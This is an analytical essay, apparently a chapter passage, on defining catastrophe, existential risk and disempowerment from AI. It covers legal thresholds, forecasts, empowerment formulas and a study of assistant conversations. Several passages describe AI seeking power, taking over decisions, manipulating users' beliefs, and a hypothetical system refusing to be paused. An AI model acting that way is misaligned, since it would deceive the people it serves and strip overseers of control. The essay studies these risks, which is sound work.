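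The threshold also rises with the population. With about 8.3 billion people alive, 10% is 830 million, so 900 million deaths would be a catastrophe. If the population passes nine billion, as the United Nations projects, 900 million deaths would fall below the threshold.

"Extinction" in the tournament meant a population below 5,000. This threshold is easier to apply than a requirement that everyone has died, and it gives the same answer in most scenarios. It gives the wrong answer if 4,000 survivors repopulate the planet, or if 6,000 people are alive but can no longer have children.

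### Existential catastrophe as lost potential

Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, treats humanity's ability to recover as the most important criterion. In a 2013 paper, he defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a tyranny they can never escape.

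These definitions use "catastrophe" only in its gravest sense, for events from which humanity can't recover. They exclude the death of a billion people followed by full recovery, which is very clearly a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. That exclusion is right for deciding which dangers humanity can't safely handle by trial and error.

However, "potential" is as vague as the word it helps to define. Ord explains it as the set of all futures that remain open to us, and he deliberately doesn't specify how to get from that set to an amount of potential. He mentions two possible measures, the value of the best future we can still reach and the value we could expect if we acted as well as possible from now on.

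The two measures can give very different results. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, the alternative is worth nothing, and humanity, acting as well as it can, has an 80% chance of reaching the best future. Then a tyranny takes over the world, and there is a 1% chance that anyone will ever overthrow it. The best future is still possible, so humanity has lost no potential by the first measure, but by the second its potential has fallen from 80 to 1.

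We also couldn't observe whether a loss was permanent. After a thousand years of tyranny, people still wouldn't know whether it would last for ever. They would also disagree about what makes a future desirable, as they do about other moral questions. So these definitions are fruitful for setting priorities and simply worded, but they are much less exact than the tournament's, and nobody could use one to settle Ruth and Omar's next bet.

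### The expected-value version

In a short paper of 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed a definition that avoids the word "potential". An existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. In symbols, if E₁ is the expected value of the future before the event and E₂ is its expected value afterwards, the event is an existential catastrophe if

(E₁ − E₂) / E₁ is large.

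The definition doesn't specify how large the loss of expected value must be, so let us say at least half. It deals well with the tyranny that has a 1% chance of falling. Expected value drops from 80 to 1, a loss of almost 99%, so the tyranny counts as a catastrophe and we don't have to decide whether the loss is permanent.

But the expected-value definition also has some odd consequences. Suppose a nuclear war reduces the chance of the good future from 80% to 20%. Expected value falls by three-quarters, so the war is an existential catastrophe. A century later, the survivors have rebuilt civilisation and the chance is 80% again. Humanity has then had an existential catastrophe and recovered from it, and could have another in the next century. (Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly raises expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", and the recovery might be one.) The possibility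 of recovery weakens the link between the term "existential catastrophe" and the argument that we get no second chance.

Because the definition is based on the fraction of expected value lost, whether an event is an existential catastrophe also depends on how likely a good future was beforehand. An event that reduces the chance of a good future from 1% to 0.4% destroys 60% of expected value and counts as one. An event that reduces it from 90% to 50% destroys 44% and doesn't count, although it removes more than sixty times as much expected value in absolute terms.

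A third difficulty is which probabilities to use when calculating expected value. Imagine that astronomers discover a comet that will probably hit the Earth. If expected value depends on our evidence, it falls sharply when the comet is discovered. The discovery would then count as the existential catastrophe, even though it gives people their only chance of deflecting the comet. If expected value depends on objective chances instead, it may have been close to zero long before the discovery, because the comet's path already made the impact certain. The impact would then cause almost no further loss of expected value, even though it killed everyone.

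Defining catastrophe as a loss of expected value also causes a problem if the future is expected to contain more suffering than happiness. If E₁ is −10 and extinction is worth 0, extinction raises expected value and so doesn't count as a catastrophe. Some people would accept that conclusion, but a definition shouldn't commit everyone else to it.

Finally, the word "event" does some of the same work as "single incident" does in the American laws. Twenty setbacks that each destroyed 10% of the remaining expected value would leave only

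0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or 12% of it, yet none of the twenty would be an existential catastrophe. We could treat all twenty as one long event, but then somebody has to decide where an event begins and ends.

This version is less exact than its formula makes it look, because applying it requires a probability and a value for every possible future, and two careful judges could differ about both by a factor of a thousand. It works best for comparing ways of reducing risk using one person's estimates, since the same assumptions then apply to each option. Ord's later definition is closer to what people mean when they say that a loss is final.

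### Five scenarios

Each of the following invented scenarios is meant to separate some of the definitions from the others.

- A frontier model, acting without human oversight, carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property and kills nobody.
- Terrorists use a frontier model's expert advice to engineer a pathogen, and the outbreak kills 60 people.
- A similar outbreak kills 900 million people within two years. The survivors rebuild everything within a century.
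- Governments gradually hand their decisions to AI systems until people can never take political control back. Nobody dies, no property is damaged, and life is comfortable.
- AI systems cause 10,000 deaths over ten years, in thousands of unconnected incidents with one or two victims each.

In the table, "open" means the definition doesn't settle the case or the verdict depends on facts the scenario leaves out. For definitions of risk, "yes" means a foreseeable and material danger of such an outcome would qualify.

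| Definition | $2 billion cyberattack | Outbreak, 60 deaths | 900 million deaths, then recovery | Permanent loss of political control | 10,000 unconnected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (California, New York, Illinois) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Serious incident (EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | Each incident, never the total |
| Systemic risk (EU) | Open | Open | Yes | Yes | Open |
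| Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Ćirković) | No | No | Yes | Open | No |
| Catastrophe (2022 tournament) | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Extinction (2022 tournament) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Existential catastrophe (Bostrom) | No | No | No | Open | No |
| Existential catastrophe (Ord) | No | No | No | Open | No |
| Existential catastrophe (Cotton-Barratt and Ord) | No | No | Open | Open | No |

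The last scenario kills more than 160 times as many people as the small outbreak, but none of the definitions clearly covers its total. The deaths have no common incident, which the state laws require, and 10,000 deaths are too few for the research definitions.

The expected-value definition doesn't settle whether the pandemic that killed 900 million people was an existential catastrophe, because the answer depends on how likely recovery seemed while people were dying. If recovery seemed unlikely then, the pandemic was an existential catastrophe even though humanity later recovered.

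The definitions differ most on permanent loss of political control. It can't be a catastrophic risk under the state laws because nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, even though those laws list "evading the control of its developer or user" as a cause. For Bostrom and Ord, whether it is a catastrophe depends on how good a future run by machines would be and on whether people have lost the ability to choose another. The second depends on what human control consists in. Many people who worry about advanced AI have this scenario in mind, but only "systemic risk", the vaguest legal term, clearly covers it.

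### How estimates change with the definition

The same participants answered questions about both of the tournament's thresholds. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes together. Participants also answered separate questions about catastrophe and extinction caused by AI. All the figures are probabilities of the event by 2100.

| Forecasters (medians) | Catastrophe, any cause | Extinction, any cause | Catastrophe from AI | Extinction from AI |
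|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the relevant field | 20% | 6% | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 2.13% | 0.38% |

These forecasts predate ChatGPT and are not a guide to what the same people would say now, but comparing them still shows how much the definition matters. For AI, changing the definition from catastrophe to extinction divided the experts' figure by four and the superforecasters' by nearly six. Replacing experts with superforecasters divided the catastrophe figure by nearly six and the extinction figure by eight. The choice of definition therefore mattered almost as much as the choice of forecaster. Depending on both choices, someone could truthfully report the risk as 12% or as 0.38%, a difference of more than thirty times.

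The two groups continued to disagree even though they used the same definition. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Since everyone was forecasting the same death tolls by the same dates, the disagreement must have come mostly from different beliefs about the world rather than different uses of words. This would have been hard to establish if each side had used its own definition.

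The tournament's two questions omit existential catastrophes that kill nobody, such as a loss of control without deaths. The risk of existential catastrophe could therefore be higher than the figures for both extinction and catastrophe. For example, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, about twelve times the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe from AI. Some of that difference may reflect takeovers in which fewer than a tenth of people die. The definition can't explain all of it, because the two numbers come from different people and Samotsvety's estimate assumed that no catastrophe would happen before sufficiently advanced AI existed.

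In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. They asked other respondents how likely the same outcome was as a result of people's inability to control advanced AI systems, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine and so doubled the median. Neither figure is an estimate of extinction alone, because both questions combined extinction with disempowerment.

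### "A 10 per cent risk of catastrophe"

Suppose a newspaper reports that experts see "a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe" from AI. If the experts used the definition in the state laws, a catastrophe would kill or seriously injure at least 51 people (leaving property damage aside), and a 10% chance of that means at least five expected casualties. If they used the tournament's definition, the expected toll is at least 83 million deaths. If they meant existential catastrophe, the number of deaths can't be inferred from the figure.

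The report should also specify a time period. If the danger is the same every year, a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2100 amounts to about 0.14% a year, whereas a 10% risk each year would make a catastrophe by 2100 almost certain.

A reader who knows someone's probability of catastrophe under one definition can't infer much about her probability under another. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the deaths of a tenth of humanity must give at least as high a chance to an outbreak or attack with more than 50 victims, but she could consistently put existential catastrophe at 1% or at 30%. To argue from her 10% that society can't rely on learning from its mistakes, she would need a further premise about how often society would be unable to recover from such disasters.

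The same caution applies to reassuring statements. A company that assesses its new model under SB 53 can correctly report no catastrophic risk even if the model could help cause a permanent loss of human control, as long as that loss involves no injuries or property damage.

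## Defining disempowerment

Whether a permanent loss of political control is a catastrophe depends partly on what it means for people to have control. Writers on AI use "disempowerment" for several kinds of loss, from humanity losing control over its future to one person losing their judgement during a conversation with a chatbot. Researchers who study artificial agents have also proposed formulas that express a person's power as a number.

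### The permanent disempowerment of humanity

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out an argument with six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at skills that confer it, such as persuasion and military strategy.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
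3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive enough to use.
4. Some systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

In 2021, Carlsmith put the probability that all this happens by 2070 at about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%.

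The fourth premise has a threshold in dollars, but the fifth has no threshold for how much power people must lose or how many may keep theirs. Carlsmith says he hasn't formulated the premises precisely enough for prediction markets, although he thinks the overall probability of permanent disempowerment is less ambiguous than the separate steps. People would clearly be disempowered if machines controlled every army and factory and ignored human wishes. But Carlsmith also imagines people sharing power with AI systems they can't remove, and it is unclear how small humanity's share would have to be to count as disempowerment.

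His argument covers only disempowerment by AI systems that people no longer control, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "disempowerment". A dictator whose machines obey him could disempower nearly everyone else, but that would not make the fifth premise true.

Carlsmith's sixth premise links disempowerment to catastrophe, and he is unusual in stating such a bridging premise. Someone who expects AI systems to create a good future could accept that they will disempower us but deny that this would be a catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) suggests another response, separating the notions of disempowerment in the fifth premise and asking whether the most troubling one will come about.

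### A gradual loss of influence

Humanity could also lose power without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because these systems have always needed human work and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and military service has to keep them fairly content, whereas one funded by oil can ignore them. If AI systems produced most of the tax revenue and did the work of the police, every government could ignore its citizens.

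Kulveit and colleagues say that people would probably end up disempowered, meaning "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment:

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are well off but have a shrinking share of economic influence | People struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy |
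| Culture | Human art flourishes but has little effect on the wider culture | People can't understand the culture around them, or it exploits them |
| State | Citizens vote, but elections hardly affect decisions | The state treats citizens as a threat or a nuisance |

The definition fits absolute disempowerment better than relative disempowerment. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP. Suppose the economy grew twentyfold while that share fell to 7%. Consumers would spend twice as much as now, so they could still command resources, but most firms would be serving other customers. This counts as disempowerment only if "meaningfully" refers to people's share of influence. That is the right reading for claims about who will steer the future, since a country whose army doubles while its neighbour's grows a hundredfold has become less secure. For claims about whether people will have enough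 to eat, the absolute amount matters more.

To track disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. Some of these proxies are weak. Laws were becoming more complex long before AI, and a company may let software make thousands of decisions that its directors could quickly reverse. Kulveit and colleagues also ask at what thresholds human influence becomes critically compromised, and how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. A more exact definition would have to answer both questions.

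Their definition is nevertheless close to what many people fear, and fruitful for deciding what a government should monitor. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption affects how likely disempowerment is, but we can reject it and keep the definition.

### Disempowerment in a single conversation

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) look for disempowerment in conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In one of their examples, a woman is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant could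 disempower her by convincing her that the forest is scrubland, by pressing her to care less about it, or by writing a public comment for her that misstates her position.

A person's values are rarely clear from transcripts, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's delusion that the government is plotting against him, for instance, counts as severe potential for distorted beliefs. In conversations with moderate or severe potential, the model also checked for signs that the distortion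 had happened, such as a user's regret about sending a message that Claude had drafted.

The study and Anthropic's own summary of it give these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
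| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorting beliefs. The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

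The rates for severe potential are also uncertain because severe cases are rare and a person checked the model's ratings on only 50 conversations. The person rated each conversation on seven scales (the three kinds of potential and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the assistant). Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time, but two ratings chosen at random from four levels would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. About 1,140 of the 110,233 remaining conversations, roughly 1%, were rated as having severe potential for distorting beliefs. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated 1% of harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would produce almost that many, and 50 conversations are too few to rule out such an error rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

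As an explication, situational disempowerment is fairly simple and helps people who want to improve assistants, but it is not very similar to the ordinary concept. A prisoner who understands his situation and lives by his values is not situationally disempowered, although prison is one of the clearest ways to lose power. Someone who misreads a train timetable counts as slightly disempowered. Sharma and colleagues accept these differences because they want to know how well people can act given their circumstances. The definition is also inexact where it depends on which values are authentically a person's own.

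### Empowerment in bits

A prisoner's main loss is of options. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of options that they called *empowerment*. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about a later state of the world:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

- A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps.
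- S′ is the state of the world afterwards.
- p(a) is the probability with which she chooses each action.
- H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, for someone who doesn't know what she did.
- H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does know.

If her actions make a large difference, knowing them removes much of the uncertainty. The formula uses whichever p(a) makes this reduction in uncertainty largest. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), this choice of p(a) is only a device for scoring her situation, not a prediction of what she will do. In the original version, she fixes her whole sequence of actions in advance. If she can adjust as she sees what happens, her empowerment is at least as high.

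If each action has one certain outcome, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the resulting state, so H(S′ | A) is zero. H(S′) is greatest, at log₂ n, when she is equally likely to bring about each of the n states she can reach. If every action leads to the same state, her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes. Unreliable controls also reduce empowerment. A switch that always works gives her 1 bit, but one that does the opposite of what she intends one time in ten gives her only 0.53 bits.

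A hypothetical operator has three reliable switches. One shuts down an AI system, one opens the gates of a dam, and one cuts the power to a factory. She can bring about 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, so her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If someone disconnects one of the switches, she can reach only four states and has 2 bits. In this example, the measure falls when she loses control, as it should.

Now suppose someone disconnects all three and gives her switches for three coloured lamps instead. She can no longer stop the AI system or affect anything else that matters, but she can still produce eight states, so the measure is still 3 bits.

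The measure fails on similarity because it doesn't change when she loses the power to stop the system, which is a clear case of disempowerment. The formula is as exact and simple as before, but it isn't fruitful for warning anyone, because we can't infer from "3 bits" that she can prevent an accident.

We can repair the example by deciding which differences count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a *sensor*, which selects the parts of the future state that the agent wants to control. With a sensor that records only whether the AI system is running, the operator has 1 bit of empowerment before the change and none afterwards. But somebody has to choose the sensor, and the formula provides no basis for choosing it, so two people who disagree about which decisions matter will also disagree about who has lost power.

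If the sensor belongs to the operator, empowerment also depends on what she can perceive. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't detect where the box is, so being able to push it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. Similarly, if the operator's screen always reads "running", her shutdown switch adds nothing to her empowerment even if it works. This partly captures Sharma and colleagues' concern with false beliefs, since someone who can't see the effects of her choices can't use those choices to control what happens.

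### POWER, an average over goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a different measure, which they call POWER. It is the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do if she pursued each goal as well as possible. In simplified form,

POWER(s) = the average over goals g of V(s, g),

where V(s, g) is the best result she can get for goal g from situation s. They used the measure to study AI systems, not people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises their main result as a statistical tendency for power-seeking to be optimal across a wide range of objectives. POWER is therefore fruitful in Carnap's sense, because it supports general theorems.

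Suppose that each goal gives every state a random value between 0 and 1. The best of n states is then worth n / (n + 1) on average, so the operator's POWER is 8/9 (0.89) with eight states and 4/5 (0.80) with four. It is 0.89 again with the coloured lamps, because a difference in lamps affects a state's value as much as a difference in dams. We get a different answer only if we choose the goals ourselves. Suppose half are to keep the AI system running and half are to shut it down, with a value of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Her POWER is then 1 with the switch and 0.5 without it, because without the switch the system keeps running.

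The choice of goals raises two further difficulties. An operator who can't affect the system still scores 0.5, because half of the goals happen to match what it does anyway. If we included only her current goals, and she wanted the system to keep running, removing the switch wouldn't lower her score. An AI system could then disempower people without lowering their scores, by persuading them to want whatever it was going to do. So the goals should include those that people might reasonably come to have.

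### Adding up many people's power

Both formulas apply to one agent at a time, so claims about humanity require some way of combining people's scores. Suppose ten people have 3 bits each, for a total of 30. One of them then becomes ruler, increases his own power to 21 bits and reduces everyone else's to 1 bit. The total is still 30, although the other nine have lost most of their options.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes axioms that exclude this result. Transferring power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total, and some losses to one person must be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. A simple formula that satisfies both gives a person with x bits a score of −2^(−x). Ten people with 3 bits each then have a total score of −10/8 = −1.25. After the ruler seizes power, the nine others have 1 bit each and score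 −9/2 = −4.5 together, while he scores almost zero, so the total is much lower. Other formulas also satisfy these axioms, and choosing one requires deciding how much inequality matters.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham propose building such a measure into an AI system, which would aim to increase the combined power of all humans instead of earning some other reward. They try this in a small simulated world. They think it could be safer than the usual approach, but they expect that the system might manipulate people's beliefs, shift power from some people to others, or sometimes refuse to let people pause it. It would do these things only when they increased the total, so Heitzig and Potham aren't sure they would be undesirable. But people who can't pause a machine have clearly lost control of it, so if the measure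 rises when that happens, there is reason to doubt the measure.

Helping one person can also reduce another's power by accident. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tests an artificial assistant in 110 simulated layouts that contain a user and a bystander. When the assistant maximised only the user's empowerment, it reduced the bystander's in 106 layouts. When it maximised the sum of the two, the bystander did better in 52% of those 106 layouts and saw no significant change in the rest. In at least one layout, protecting the bystander left the user considerably worse off. These worlds are very simple, but they show that an AI can empower its user while disempowering someone else.

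### The candidates on Carnap's criteria

| Candidate | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent disempowerment of roughly all humanity | High, but excludes a dictator with obedient machines | Low: no threshold | Good for stating the argument about misaligned AI, poor for early warning | High |
| Loss of influence over economy, culture and state | High | Low: "meaningfully" is undefined | Good for deciding what to monitor | Moderate |
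| Situational disempowerment | Low: leaves out the prisoner | Moderate: ratings are possible, but authentic values are hard to identify | Good for improving assistants | Moderate |
| Empowerment | Low, unless the sensor records what matters | High, once someone fixes the states, the sensor and the number of steps | Good for simulations, and for warning only with a suitable sensor | High |
| POWER | Depends on the goals | High, once someone fixes the goals | Good for theorems | Moderate |
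| Combined human power | Depends on the goals and on how scores are combined | High in simulations, low for real societies | Good for designing and testing AI systems | Low |

Each candidate is worse than another on at least one criterion, so the choice depends on the purpose. A government that wants early warning could combine the second candidate with the fourth. It would list the most important decisions in the economy, culture and the state, and check whether anything people do still changes the outcome of each. This is less exact than a measurement in bits, but the government would notice if it lost a shutdown switch.

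### Extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"

The best-known survey figures on disempowerment combine it with extinction. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% when the question was about future AI advances and 10% when it was about people's inability to control AI. A third wording was about AI advances within the next hundred years. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%.

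The 5% figure is the median of 1,321 answers. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority of respondents gave much higher probabilities.

The vagueness of "disempowerment" may have contributed to the doubling of the estimate when the question named human inability to control AI, rather than "future AI advances", as the cause. A lasting inability to control the most powerful machines is already a kind of disempowerment, so respondents who read the question that way would have found it easy to infer the outcome from the cause. Respondents asked about "future AI advances" may have thought mainly of extinction. AI Impacts could test this by asking about extinction and disempowerment separately under each wording. If only the disempowerment figure doubled, the overlap in meaning would be the likely cause.

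*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the question about future advances. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. This doesn't tell us much about the wording, because the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, answered more than two years later, and picked from ranges instead of writing a number. The question also had an added parenthesis with the word "unimpeded".

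A respondent who answers 5% may mean 4% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse. The difference matters because the two claims need different evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats them as separate endpoints. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain why people scattered across the planet could not survive or adapt. Permanent disempowerment only requires that AI systems take over the decisions that matter and that people can never take them back.

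"Similarly severe" is also ambiguous. Some respondents will have excluded a comfortable life under machines that nobody can overrule, because it is much better than extinction, while others will have included it because humanity would have lost its future in both cases. The 2023 answers are now mainly of historical interest, but any later survey that repeats the phrase will have the same problem.

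### From individual users to humanity

Suppose a newspaper cites Sharma and colleagues to report that AI is already disempowering people, then adds that experts regard disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. The newspaper has used "disempower" in two senses. In Sharma and colleagues' sense, "AI disempowers people" is true if a chatbot misleads a single user, so the claim is compatible with almost any future. In Carlsmith's sense, it is true only if people lose control and never recover it.

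To connect the two, the newspaper would need to assume that if many people let AI assistants shape their beliefs, values and actions, people collectively will lose their influence over society and be unable to regain it. Sharma and colleagues suggest how this might happen. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If these teams do better than people alone, but their work no longer expresses the values of the people in them, more and more of society's important work could drift away from human values.

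Sharma and colleagues add that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. That seems right, since people could lose their influence as employers and ministries replaced their staff with machines, even if every assistant were honest and respectful and people understood what was happening. Conversely, chatbots could mislead many individuals in a country whose parliament and courts worked as well as before.

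The premise also depends on whether the distortions push people in the same direction. Suppose conversations with an assistant lead 50,000 people to change sides in an evenly split election with ten million voters. If each is equally likely to move either way, the changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the margin by a few hundred votes. If all 50,000 move the same way, the margin shifts by 100,000. A single model that talks to millions of people could plausibly have the second effect, but a count of distorted conversations can't show whether it does.

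One finding does support part of the bridging premise. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people may give up influence because each step looks attractive. The share of such conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the assistants had changed or different users were submitting ratings. To test the rest of the premise, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years and check whether companies and governments had become less responsive to them.

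### Consent and reversibility

Anthropic describes the users in its study as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. Sharma and colleagues don't think deference is disempowering in itself, since children rightly defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to let others decide. Carlsmith is concerned only with disempowerment that AI systems impose on us. He thinks humanity might one day be right to share power with them, provided it does so by choice and with full knowledge of what it is doing.

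Defining disempowerment as a loss of power without consent would exclude much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues, although it would fit the ordinary word quite well, because "disempowered" usually sounds like a complaint. Suppose that each of a hundred ministries freely agrees to hand its decisions to an AI system, but nobody ever agrees to the result, a government without people in it. People born later never had a chance to agree to any of it. Under this definition, people would dispute whose consent counted even if they agreed about who held the power.

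Consent fits better in the premise that disempowerment is bad than in the definition of disempowerment. A patient under anaesthetic has no power over what happens to her for two hours, and there is nothing wrong with that because she agreed to it. Carlsmith takes a similar approach when discussing his sixth premise, asking whether the "permanent and unintentional" disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe.

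Reversibility is harder to leave out, because people still have a power if they can take it back at will. But they may need time to take it back. Suppose people would need a year's work to replace the AI system that runs the electricity grid. If a sensor records whether that system is in charge, their empowerment is zero over a day and 1 bit over two years. The number of steps in the formula therefore measures the degree of reversibility, and a loss is permanent if empowerment is zero over every period.

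A practical definition needs a time limit, because nobody could check every period. It could count humanity as disempowered over a particular decision if nothing people did, even together, could change the outcome within ten years. Engineers could test this for the grid by planning a replacement and rehearsing parts of it. The definition would still count some recoverable losses as disempowerment, so anyone arguing that humanity gets no second chance would have to show separately that people couldn't recover later.

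## Whether to keep the old word, divide it or drop it

Someone who has chosen a definition still has to decide what to call it. OpenAI kept the existing word "AGI" for its definition, whereas AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence". The choice affects which arguments people can keep making with the old word, and whether they notice that its meaning has changed.

### Strawson's objection and Carnap's reply

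In 1963, the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that a scientific definition cannot solve a problem about an everyday concept. To offer one, he wrote, is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to a man who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

In one of his examples, a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. It can't be both, and neither of them seems mistaken, so the plate seems neither warm nor cold. If we replace "warm" with "high in temperature", the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can show that one of them is wrong. But we still don't know why the original argument seemed convincing. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, points out that Strawson's objection is narrower than people usually suppose. It applies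 only to puzzles that arise from a concept, and only when the new concept replaces the old one.

Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap also thought that many philosophical problems result only from the ambiguity of ordinary language, so nothing is lost if they vanish when we restate them precisely.

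Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, finds the reply inadequate because Strawson's philosopher, unlike the bacteriologist, wants to learn how to use the pocketknife properly, and a microtome doesn't help with that.

Now consider Nadia, who fears that AI is disempowering the people of her town. The council used to choose among 16 possible budgets. A program now sets the budget, and the council chooses among 15 programmes for the summer festival. A researcher defines disempowerment as the fraction of the council's empowerment, in bits, that it has lost. If every choice has a certain outcome, the loss is

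1 − log₂ 15 / log₂ 16 = 1 − 3.91 / 4 ≈ 0.02.

He tells Nadia that disempowerment in her town stands at 2%. She replies that he has changed the subject.

Nadia is right, but not for Strawson's reason. She wants to know whether the townspeople can still decide anything important, and she isn't puzzled by the concept of disempowerment. Like Carnap's bacteriologist, she would gladly use a better tool, but the researcher's measure is the wrong one for her question. A measure that counted only decisions about schools, water and policing could serve her well and would be just as formal.

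Maher's reply to Strawson is better than Carnap's. To find out whether an ordinary sentence S is true, we can construct a precise counterpart S′ and find out whether S′ is true. This doesn't settle whether S is true, but it can help in three ways, all of which apply to Nadia's case.

- Trying to write S′ often shows that S was incomplete. The researcher would have to ask Nadia which decisions she means, and over what period.
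- If the precise concept has matched the ordinary one in other cases, it will probably match in this one. The researcher could calculate the score for towns that have plainly lost their self-government, for example because the state took over their finances. If those towns also score about 2%, the score tells Nadia nothing.
- We can translate the argument about S′ back into ordinary words and see whether it still convinces us. "The council can bring about nearly as many different results as before" is true, but Nadia would immediately ask what the results were.

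Maher applied this method to the philosopher Jean Nicod's claim that finding something that is both F and G makes "All F are G" more probable. In making the claim precise, Maher found that its truth depends on what else we know, which Nicod hadn't specified. He then proved that the precise version is false when there is no background evidence, and argued that the proof also makes sense in ordinary terms.

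These arguments require both the old concept and the new one. Pinder calls an explication *partial* if it introduces a new concept beside the old one, and *full* if the new concept also replaces the old one in the relevant context. If the council adopted the researcher's score and allowed no other sense of "disempowerment" at its meetings, Nadia would have no word for what the score missed. An explication of disempowerment should therefore stay partial at least until people have good reason to trust the new measure.

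Queloz (2022) argues in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem* that precision gives people a reason to accept a new concept only if precision is already one of their aims. The researcher has that aim, since he wants to publish a comparison of towns, but he can't assume that Nadia shares it. Telling her that his concept is more precise than hers is therefore not enough, and he needs to explain what it will do for her.

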